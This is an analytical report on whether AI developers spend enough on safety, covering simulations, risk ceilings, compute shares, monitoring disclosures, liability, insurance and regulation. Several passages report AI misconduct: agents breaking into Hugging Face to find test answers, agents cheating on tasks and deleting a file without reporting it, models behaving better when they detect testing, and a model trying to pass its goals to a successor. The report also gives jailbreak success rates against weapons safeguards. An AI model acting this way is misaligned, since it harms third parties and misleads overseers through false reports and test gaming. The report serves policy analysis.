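In the main simulation, the developer can reduce services to customers by a total of about two months' worth, measured at the period's average. Using that allowance to raise safety research from 5 to 14.8 percent of computing throughout the period lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Starting with more than a third of computing on safety and returning to 5 percent by the halfway point lowers it to 51 percent, with the same loss to customers. Early research helps more because its results protect every later model. If the risk starts at 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

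These results come from a calibration and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 percent starting risk from AI Futures Project's example and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk to 40 percent, another figure from that example. The results are not evidence that safety research works, because that assumption is built into the model. The falls from 75 to 51 percent and from 25 to 14 percent also do not confirm each other. The model applies the same protection to both starting risks, so cumulative hazard drops by about half in each case (from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15).

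The main simulation also assumes that the danger ends with the 18-month period. In a version where it continues, a fixed split of computing with the same allowance leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe. The comparison between the two sources is more useful because it does not depend on whether the starting risk is 75 or 25 percent and changes little if the danger continues.

### Stopping until the safeguards are good enough

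A developer can avoid putting a dollar value on a catastrophe by setting a ceiling on risk and refusing to proceed until its safeguards keep risk below that ceiling, whatever the delay costs. This rule still works when bankruptcy limits the company's own losses. It also gives the company a reason to develop safeguards early, because it cannot release the next model without them.

The cost of meeting a risk ceiling can be very hard to predict. Suppose a regulator orders Fernhill to cut its yearly chance of a serious incident from 40 percent to 0.1 percent, and the first $100,000 of safeguards halves the risk. If every further $100,000 halves it again, Fernhill must spend about $864,000 a year. If the risk instead follows the power curve used for Fernhill's budget, it must spend almost $40 million, four times its income, and has to close the product.

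*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a developer that has to keep risk below a ceiling but is uncertain how long that will take. The most capable model in the scenario starts out 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. This takes about 17 months if all computing goes to safety, and the developer has at most 30 months before a rival overtakes it. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings alone take about 34 months, and the developer has to break either the ceiling or the deadline. Fixing the share of computing that goes to safety avoids this conflict by keeping development on a predictable schedule, but the level of risk then varies.

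Keeping both promises requires a large sacrifice even when it is possible. One plan keeps both by studying safety first and then resuming development. It leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, but customers lose 13 percent of five years of services, roughly 35 times as much as under the plan that leaves a 51 percent probability.

### The OpenAI pause

OpenAI's safety framework bases its limits on what a model can do. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the company had the right safeguards.

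The two-week pause that OpenAI disclosed eleven days later stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller ones. Many of Astra's training runs and tests also had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, with safety research given priority. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research", on top of the 20 percent overhead of its new monitoring. Forlini reports that the company had never before paused any development over safety.

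The pause is evidence that a developer will accept a costly delay to meet its own standard, but weaker evidence that the framework caused the delay. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face weeks earlier, so the company had good financial reasons to fix its research systems anyway. It also set the standard itself and decided when each piece of work met it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed or staged some releases, but neither is stopping. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

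### Why Anthropic gave up its fixed standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) shows how competition can weaken a ceiling on risk. The first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to keep its models' risk acceptable regardless of what other developers did.

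Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company now publishes the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do, and stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes regular reports on whether its models' benefits justify their risks.

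It still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In other situations it may pause but does not promise to.

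Anthropic's reasoning has some force. Suppose three developers each create a 1 percent risk of catastrophe a month. If one pauses, the total risk falls from about 3 percent to 2 percent, and by less if the other two speed up to take its customers. As in the race between Fernhill and its rival, all three might agree to pause together even though none would pause alone.

But a promise that depends on competitors is only useful if developers can check on each other. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The new policy therefore leaves most decisions to the company's judgment, when it has a strong financial interest in continuing. As one safeguard, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve if the company justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks from other developers.

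AI Futures Project would take the decision away from developers. It proposes that outside assessors with the same access as employees estimate each company's risk, and that the government set a maximum, for example 1 percent a month. Companies could choose how to stay below it, such as by using a safer but less efficient design or withdrawing a model they had caught trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. AI Futures Project prefers this in principle to fixed shares of computing, because a risk limit slows development only when that makes the world safer. But the group warns that companies would press assessors for low estimates and that a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked.

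A risk ceiling can also make a trade-off look like a safety guarantee. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would together have about a 42 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within 18 months. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. AI Futures Project made a judgment about costs and benefits when it chose 1 percent, because it thought a much lower figure might be impossible to meet without losing the lead to China. Stating a number at least lets outsiders debate that judgment, unlike Anthropic's standard of a "strong argument" that risk is contained.

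### Minimum shares of computing

The share of computing power spent on safety is easier to measure than the risk of catastrophe, so several proposals set a minimum for it. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for developing more capable models. The safety share would start at about 5 percent and rise once regulators had tested the arrangement.

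A developer could cheat by labelling capability research as safety research, and much research mixes the two. AI Futures Project proposes requiring developers to publish the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would then pay the full cost and give the benefits to its competitors. However, researchers might avoid experiments on the company's newest methods, which often most need study, because publishing them would reveal trade secrets. The proposal allows auditors to approve exceptions.

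Another weakness of fixed shares, according to AI Futures Project, is that they gain most of the extra time early, when models are less dangerous. It would rather developers slowed down late, when more capable AI systems could help with safety research. Gan's simulations instead support doing most of the safety research, and making any cuts to capability research, near the start. The disagreement is largely about whether safety research becomes more productive as models improve. Gan's main simulation assumes it does not. In that model, raising safety research's share of computing relative to customers' over time could make sense only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period.

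Earlier targets were similar in size. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20 percent of the computing it had secured by then on controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Actual spending may be far lower. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research computing in one week of 2026. If research used three quarters of Anthropic's computing, safety work would have taken 4.5 percent of the total, less than a fifth of the AI Futures Project's minimum.

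The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes a conditional version. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. Only developers that crossed a set threshold would face pressure to move computing power and staff from that research to customers, new applications or safety. IFP argues that slowing AI does real harm, such as delaying cures for diseases, and that a threshold avoids most of this harm if the danger never appears. The plan depends on someone noticing the danger in time, so IFP also wants the government to get more information about automated research now.

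The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, includes none of these minimums. As Gan describes it, the companies agreed to monitor their models, with checks by independent auditors and a board committee, but the accord sets no amount of computing for safety research. Enforcing a minimum would require better records. Anthropic manages its computing as a single pool, and its 6 percent estimate relies on labels that staff applied as best they could.

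## Checking whether developers spend too little

Economic theory predicts that a company will spend too little on preventing harm when other people bear most of it. This prediction is hard to check for AI developers because they rarely publish what they spend on safeguards or how much harm they expect those safeguards to prevent.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct test compares a company's spending with the social optimum. Using Fernhill's figures, we can calculate that a budget of $347,000 is $553,000 too small. To do the same for a real developer, an outsider would need to know the expected harm to everyone and how much each extra dollar reduces it. Even the developer may not know these.

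It is easier to look for cheap, effective protections that a company does not use. A probe cascade would cost Fernhill about $41,000 a year in computing, so it would only have to prevent 0.4 percent of the $10 million total expected harm to cover that. If Fernhill had already built one and left it switched off, an outsider could conclude, without a precise estimate of anything else, that the company was spending too little.

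Comparing similar developers also helps. If two developers sell equally capable models to the same kinds of customer and one has much weaker safeguards, at least one of them is probably spending the wrong amount. The comparison doesn't show which, since the developer with stronger safeguards could be overspending.

Finally, an outsider can check whether companies spend more on safeguards when a law makes them pay for more of the harm they cause. A company that already counted everyone's losses would have no reason to spend more, so an increase suggests that it had been ignoring some of them. Increases after a scandal are harder to interpret. 赵's *“AI安全”的市场意义* reports that Barclays analysts compared today's AI incidents with Meta's 2018 privacy crisis, after which Meta added tens of thousands of people to its safety and compliance work. Meta may have spent too little before the crisis, but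 it also learned from the crisis how large the risk was.

### Why a low share of the budget proves little

The percentage of its budget that a developer should spend on safety depends on how much protection each dollar buys, as Fernhill's social optimum shows. Critics often point to how small the current percentage is, but that alone doesn't establish that developers spend too little.

| Cost of halving the risk | Social optimum | Share of Fernhill's $10 million income |
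|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $306,000 | 3% |
| $100,000 | $900,000 | 9% |
| $1 million | $2,162,000 | 22% |

If Fernhill spent 4 percent of its income on safeguards, that would be more than enough in the top row and less than a fifth of the right amount in the bottom row.

The percentage also changes when the rest of the budget does. Suppose a developer uses 6 units of computing on safety and 94 on everything else. If it doubles the 94 to 188, the safety share falls from 6 percent to about 3 percent, although every safeguard is still running. The extra computing could produce a more dangerous model, so the safeguards may no longer be adequate, but the percentage can't show whether they are.

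### What developers disclose

Anthropic has published more about its computing than most developers. It posted the figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6 percent of research computing between July 13 and 20, while AI-driven research took about 12 percent.

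The 6 percent is a share of research computing only, so it leaves out the classifiers that check customers' requests. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) also reports Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model. A team that spends a month reading transcripts, for example, costs a lot in salaries but uses almost no computing. The figure also covers only one week, and a single large training run could change the split.

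The same disclosure describes how Anthropic monitors the AI agents that work on its own systems. In August, these agents made more than a billion decisions, and a monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of them, about one in 47,000, before they took effect. Another monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these reach a person. At an hour each, reviewing those 50 would take little more than one full-time job. Whether 50 is enough depends on how many serious cases are among the other 99,950, which Anthropic could estimate by having staff read a random sample.

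Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Such a corporation has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose. That duty allows Anthropic to spend more on safeguards than would be most profitable, but it does not set an amount.

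Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic is playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both readings are fair, but they are weak evidence about Anthropic's safeguards budget, because such filings are meant to warn investors about risks to their money, and a company selling shares has good reason to sound like an ordinary business. Mowshowitz also calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. If Anthropic is spending too little on safeguards, a shortage of cash is not the reason, although a shortage of computing power or qualified staff could be.

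OpenAI's disclosures are harder to turn into a total. OpenAI has said that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used for the inference it monitors, but The Next Web points out that the company hasn't said what share of its total computing that inference uses. Monitoring would add 10 percent to the total if the share is half, and 2 percent if it is a tenth.

OpenAI's 2023 promise to spend 20 percent of its computing on controlling superintelligent AI shows why a headline percentage needs checking. The percentage applied only to computing OpenAI had already secured, so the amount was fixed. If OpenAI's computing tripled every year, that amount would equal only about 2 percent of its computing two years later. In May 2024 the two leaders of the team doing this work left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never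 received the promised computing and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Outsiders had no published accounts that would have let them spot this earlier.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* instead measures the share of developers' published research that is about safety, and finds a clear downward trend at Anthropic. Its author concedes that the amount of safety research may not have changed, because the teams that build products such as Claude Code may have started to publish more. Developers can also keep useful safety research private, so publication counts are a poor guide to spending.

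### Outside ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, has a panel of outside experts grade developers on their public documents and their answers to a questionnaire. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), no company scored above C+. The panel found that more companies were testing for severe risks but that the outside reviews were "far from independent". xAI had set numerical limits on risk without saying what it would do if a model crossed them.

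The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. It describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The timing is consistent with rules changing what companies do, but writing a longer document costs much less than running better safeguards, so the index isn't evidence that spending rose.

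Developers earn these grades for openness as well as protection. A developer that publishes nothing loses marks even if its safeguards work, but describing weaknesses in detail gives reviewers more to criticise. The panel can judge whether a policy looks serious, but it can't see how much the developer spends on it.

The *International AI Safety Report* draws on a broader group of people, including more than 100 expert contributors, advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, and reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In it, Bengio and colleagues summarise existing research and do not recommend policies. They conclude that developers may have too little incentive to reduce harm that falls on others. This conclusion is tentative because they base it on economic reasoning and do not measure any shortfall. One study they cite found that companies had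 kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

### Protection that deployers leave unused

The evidence is more concrete for companies that use AI than for those that develop it. In IBM's 2025 study of 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach, 13 percent reported an attack on their AI models or applications, and 97 percent of those lacked proper controls on who or what could access the AI. Of all the breached organisations, 63 percent had no policy for governing AI or were still writing one. IBM sponsored the study and sells products that would fill these gaps.

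The 97 percent figure is limited evidence that proper controls prevent attacks. It describes about 76 organisations, and IBM gives no comparable figure for organisations whose AI was not attacked. If 97 percent of those also lacked proper controls, the figure would show only that such controls are rare.

The Cloud Security Alliance's finding that 74 percent of organisations gave AI agents unneeded privileges is better evidence of underinvestment. Removing an unneeded privilege uses no computing and does not slow the agent down. Suppose Fernhill's staff could review its agents' permissions in 200 hours, at $100 an hour, and that this cut the chance of a serious agent incident from 5 to 4.5 percent. Fernhill would spend $20,000 to reduce its expected losses by $100,000 a year. The 74 percent figure may be too high, because the Alliance's members include companies that sell security and because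 which privileges an agent needs is a matter of judgment. But even if the true share is much lower, many companies are neglecting a safeguard that would save them more than it costs.

That kind of mistake has little to do with externalities, because Fernhill would be neglecting its own interests. Ignorance is a more likely cause. In EY's 2025 survey, only 12 percent of executives correctly identified the right controls for five AI risks. Liability for harm to outsiders will not help much if a company's managers don't know which protections to buy, but a published list of basic controls might.

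### How far products differ

In December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat, meaning that they exploit a loophole to appear successful without properly doing the task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

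The results for some of the models, including those that InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports, were:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
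| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating can harm other companies, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. The table also shows that much lower rates of cheating are possible, so a business that lets an agent delete files has good reason to ask why its supplier's model cheats in half of these runs.

But the table does not rank developers by how much they spend. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, a wider gap than the one between OpenAI's best model and Grok, though presumably the same safety culture produced them all. The differences could come from a model's age or size, or from a training flaw that is easy to fix once someone notices it. Developers also have a commercial reason to reduce cheating, because it annoys paying customers. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that a developer protects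 people who are not its customers.

Gray Swan's tests of misuse are closer to that question. When attackers sought help with chemical weapons, a single attempt got past Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards 5.7 percent of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4 percent of the time. For biological weapons, the rates were 6.2 and 2.9 percent. These gaps are much smaller than the gaps in cheating. Since an attacker can try again, even at the lower rates a developer must rely on monitoring and account closures, which the tests do not measure. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a model may behave better in any of these tests than it does in actual use.

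Counting real incidents avoids that problem, but the count depends partly on how hard developers look for them. Barclays cites a tally of ten incidents involving OpenAI's models between July and September 2026 and ten at other developers. Its analysts suggest that companies such as Google and Microsoft may have reported no incidents like the Hugging Face attack because they had already taken more care. They may also not have looked as hard. Anthropic's first review of its own transcripts missed one of its four break-ins, and a company that never did a review would have reported none.

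### The precedent in cybersecurity

Researchers have looked longer for underinvestment in ordinary computer security, with mixed results. In *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016), Sasha Romanosky analysed a database of more than 12,000 incidents and found that a typical one cost the company less than $200,000. This was about as much as the company spent on computer security in a year, and only 0.4 percent of its revenue.

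By those figures, most companies were not obviously spending too little to protect their own interests. If a company has a typical incident once every few years and spends as much on security each year as one incident costs, it is already above the Gordon–Loeb ceiling for incidents of that size. The risk of a rare, very large breach could justify spending above that ceiling. Romanosky's figures cover only what incidents cost the company, so they don't show whether it spent enough to protect the people whose data it held.

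Data breach laws give some evidence on whether companies spend too little on security. In 2003, American states began requiring companies to tell people when a breach exposed their data. Because states acted at different times, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) could compare those with and without a law in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* They found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent on average. Companies may have improved their security to avoid embarrassing announcements, which would mean that they had been spending too little before. But warned customers could also have protected themselves, for example by cancelling a card, and the study cannot fully separate the two effects.

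The executives Gordon, Loeb and their colleagues interviewed gave little weight to harm outside the firm, which supports the first explanation. Together, these studies make it likely that companies underinvested in protecting other people, but they give no reliable figure for how much. AI developers today are probably underinvesting too, and there is no reliable figure for them either.

### Who pays for monitoring

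Some evidence suggests that developers are willing to spend heavily. OpenAI told The Register, a technology news site, that it would not pass on the cost of its new monitoring to customers, although it does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030. Large business customers can also demand protection before they sign a contract, and Gray Swan intends its tracker partly for companies choosing between models.

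OpenAI's promise is encouraging, but it is easier to keep for internal research than for a product with thin margins. At Fernhill, monitoring all traffic at a 20 percent overhead would cost a tenth of a cent per request. Fernhill earns one cent per request, so it could recover the cost by raising its prices 10 percent, but customers could then move to a rival that does not monitor. If it absorbed the cost instead, its owners would earn less or its engineers would have less computing for other work. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom similarly told Axios that the length and strength of OpenAI's slowdown would depend partly on market pressure.

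If the whole industry adopted monitoring, Barclays projects that it would add $44 billion in computing costs in 2027 and $76 billion in 2028, about 18 percent of the industry's basic computing bill in both years.

| Computing in 2027, as Barclays projects it | Basic cost | Cost of monitoring at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Early training on large amounts of text | $28 billion | None |
| Later training, including reinforcement learning | $104 billion | $21 billion |
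| Inference | $114 billion | $23 billion |
| Total | $246 billion | $44 billion |

More than half of the projected cost depends on the assumption that customers' requests will need the same monitoring as OpenAI's research. If monitoring those requests added 2 percent, the most that Anthropic's self-assessment adds, the total for 2027 would be about $23 billion. Barclays also assumes that almost every model in use by then will be at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the level at which OpenAI starts monitoring training.

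Barclays expects developers to be able to afford monitoring. Some leading developers keep more than 80 percent of their inference revenue after paying for computing, and the bank expects that margin to fall towards 65 percent as safety costs grow. Monitoring alone could not lower the margin that much. If a developer charges $1.00 for work that costs 20 cents to run, a 20 percent overhead raises the cost to 24 cents and lowers the margin from 80 to 76 percent. For the margin to reach 65 percent, the cost would have to rise to 35 cents, or prices would have to fall. The projection suggests that the most profitable developers can pay for monitoring without losing money on each request, but it includes no estimate of the harm that monitoring would prevent.

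Companies can also spend too much on one safeguard, as Fernhill would have done by buying Anthropic's last-generation classifiers. A company that blocks harmless biology questions while giving its agents access they don't need is spending too much on one protection and too little on another, and neither mistake would show up in its total budget.

### Judging one company's budget

Better records would make these judgments easier. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers log every job their chips run, including how much computing it used, who ran it, on which model and for what purpose, and then publish the totals. They warn that a company could evade the basic version, but argue that stricter audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. That is accurate enough to tell whether capability research takes 66 percent of a developer's computing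 or 20 percent, the two cases in their example, but not whether safety gets 4 percent or 8 percent if the error is in percentage points.

Until such records exist, an investor, customer or regulator can still learn a good deal by asking a developer or deployer these questions:

- How much did you spend on safeguards over a full year, in dollars, staff and computing? The answer should separate safety research from the safeguards that run on customers' traffic, and give amounts as well as percentages.
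- Who outside the company has checked those figures, and could they see the underlying records?
- Which cheap protections have you decided not to use, and why? Unneeded agent privileges and unmonitored payments are good places to start.
- How did the product perform when outsiders attacked it with all its safeguards running, and what did you change afterwards?
- How many alerts did your monitors raise, how many did a person read, and what did you find in a random sample of the conversations that raised none?
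- How many harmless requests do you refuse? A company that doesn't know cannot tell whether its filters are worth their cost.
- When has a safeguard delayed a release or lost you a customer, and how much did that cost?
- If your product caused serious harm to people who are not your customers, how much of the loss would you have to pay? If the answer is very little, a budget that the company calls sufficient is probably sufficient only for the company.

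## Liability, insurance and regulation

A company has little reason to prevent harm it doesn't pay for. Courts can change this by making the company compensate its victims, and insurers by charging it more when its safeguards are weak. Governments can also require particular protections or help companies share the cost of them.

### Making the company pay

Suppose the law made Fernhill pay for half, or all, of the harm that its incidents do to other people. With the same power curve as before, the results would be:

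| Share of external harm that Fernhill pays | Best budget | Chance of an incident | Fernhill's total cost | Everyone's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $347,000 | 8.9% | $794,000 | $2,583,000 |
| Half | $675,000 | 5.2% | $1,449,000 | $1,966,000 |
| All | $900,000 | 4% | $1,900,000 | $1,900,000 |

Compensation only moves money from Fernhill to its victims, so it does not add to the total cost to society. Charging Fernhill for half of the external harm removes about 90 percent of the social cost of its underinvestment, because the first safeguards it adds are the most valuable. Courts can therefore do a lot of good without pricing harm exactly, although legal fees would use up some of the gain.

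The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for reasonable care in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A precaution is due when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. If a safeguard lowers the probability without removing it, P is the size of the reduction. Suppose a $300,000 monitor would cut the chance of an incident at Fernhill by four percentage points. An incident costs everyone $25 million, so the monitor prevents $1 million of expected loss, and Fernhill is negligent if it does not buy it. Without liability, Fernhill would not buy it, because its own share of the saving is only $200,000.

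If a court applied the formula to every extra dollar, it would expect Fernhill to spend $900,000. Fernhill would comply, because if it spent less it would have to pay for other people's losses as well as its own. Its total cost would be $1.1 million, compared with $1.9 million under strict liability, and victims would bear the $800,000 a year difference. Both rules lead to the same budget, but only strict liability gives Fernhill a reason to drop a feature that, even with good safeguards, does more harm to others than it earns.

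Negligence also requires the court to know how much protection a dollar buys, which even developers can barely estimate. If a judge accepted $500,000 as reasonable based on what similar companies do, Fernhill would spend exactly that and leave other people with $1.33 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the court only has to establish what caused the harm and how large it was.

With AI, even the cause of a harm can be hard to prove. If only a quarter of the harm led to successful claims, Fernhill's best budget under strict liability would be $532,000. Courts could make up for the missing claims by quadrupling the damages, but many legal systems restrict awards that exceed the victim's actual loss.

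### How courts have treated AI products

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the lawsuit against Character.AI and Google over a 14-year-old's suicide go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about alleged defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This matters for safeguards because leaving out an age check is a design decision. The companies settled before a jury could decide whether the app was defective.

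A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. Its reasons included that the journalist who received the answer did not believe it, and that OpenAI had not been negligent, since it had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them. Walters argued that it was careless to run a system known to make things up, but the court replied that this would amount to strict liability. On this reasoning, spending on safeguards prevents some harm and also gives a developer a defence when harm happens anyway.

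The EU is moving towards strict liability. Its revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of data will have to prove that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless.

### Companies that cannot pay

Liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) shows that judgment-proof injurers, meaning those that cannot fully pay what they owe, take too little care under strict liability.

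Negligence can work better in this situation. Suppose Fernhill, which is worth $50 million, has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $500 million of harm to others, and a $300,000 safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents $2.5 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the safeguard reduces Fernhill's expected payments from $500,000 to $250,000, so Fernhill does not buy it. Under negligence, the safeguard reduces those payments from $500,000 to nothing, so Fernhill buys it. If the safeguard cost $1 million, Fernhill would refuse it under either rule, even though it would still be well worth the money for society. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* also finds that the two rules give such injurers different incentives, but in its analysis strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money instead of effort.

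Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006) point out in *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?* that a company that might go bankrupt can also spend too much on precautions, or spend on the wrong ones. Money it spends on precautions is no longer available to victims after an accident, so they bear part of the cost. The company also has a reason to prefer precautions that make an accident less likely over those that make one less severe. Fernhill would go bankrupt in either a $10 billion disaster or a $5 billion one, so it would gain nothing by reducing the first to the second. It would therefore choose another filter over a limit on how much damage its agents can do, even if the limit would save more lives.

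Large companies can make the problem worse by leaving risky work to subsidiaries or suppliers with few assets. One remedy is to require every company in a risky business to hold a minimum amount of money. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such a rule can improve care but may also exclude small companies whose products would do more good than harm. A start-up with $2 million and an excellent safety record could not meet a $50 million requirement. Compulsory insurance would instead let it operate if it could afford the premium.

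### Insurance

An insurer that knows how good a company's safeguards are can charge careless companies higher premiums before anyone gets hurt. Suppose Fernhill must insure against all the harm it does to others, and the premium equals the insurer's expected payout.

| Fernhill's safeguards | Premium | Fernhill's own expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $347,000 | $1,789,000 | $447,000 | $2,583,000 |
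| $900,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $1,900,000 |

Fernhill now saves $683,000 a year by choosing the social optimum. If the insurer cannot see the safeguards and charges every company the same premium, more protection no longer lowers it, and Fernhill returns to spending $347,000. If the policy also covers Fernhill's own losses, Fernhill has no financial reason to spend anything. Economists call this moral hazard. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens care when they cannot. Insurers can limit the problem by inspecting safeguards and making the company pay the first part of each loss.

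A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. In the example of the $500 million disaster, a fair premium would be $5 million a year, but Fernhill expects to lose only $500,000 a year without insurance, because bankruptcy limits its losses.

Insurers have reason to hesitate over covering AI agents, because they usually set premiums from many years of claims, which do not exist for agents. Many customers can also suffer AI losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total exceeds $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and one flaw affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of 100. If keeping $1 billion available costs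 5 percent a year, it adds $50 million to annual premiums, five times the expected claims.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for several kinds of professional and management liability policy. An exclusion leaves a company to pay for its own AI incidents, which can strengthen its incentive to buy safeguards. But if the company is too small to pay, victims lose the compensation that the insurer would have provided.

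Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded the same year, links insurance to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, which covers risks such as data leaks, jailbreaks and harmful answers. This is the closest existing arrangement to a premium that rewards safeguards. Its advantage over an ordinary certificate is that the insurer loses money if its standard does not prevent losses. The record of claims is still too short to show whether companies that pass the audit have fewer incidents.

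### What the law requires

Rules can protect people whom lawsuits and insurance do not, such as victims who cannot tell which model harmed them. Some of the main AI laws require companies to run safeguards, while others mostly require them to publish what they do.

| Law | Safeguards or testing | Publication and reporting | Applies from | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: all general-purpose models | No specific safeguards | Technical documentation, summary of training data | August 2, 2025 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
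| EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Attack testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity | The above, plus serious incidents | August 2, 2025 | The same |
| EU: high-risk systems | Human oversight, robustness, protection against attacks | Technical documentation | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | The same, with lower limits for small companies |
| EU: ban on AI-made intimate images without consent and child abuse material | "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards | None specific to the ban | December 2, 2026 | 7% of turnover or €35 million, with lower limits for small companies |
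| California: large frontier developers | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Safety framework, reports on new models, serious incidents | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York: large frontier developers | The same | The same | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover those behind most chatbots. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, requires developers to document how they trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer could meet these requirements without running any filters.

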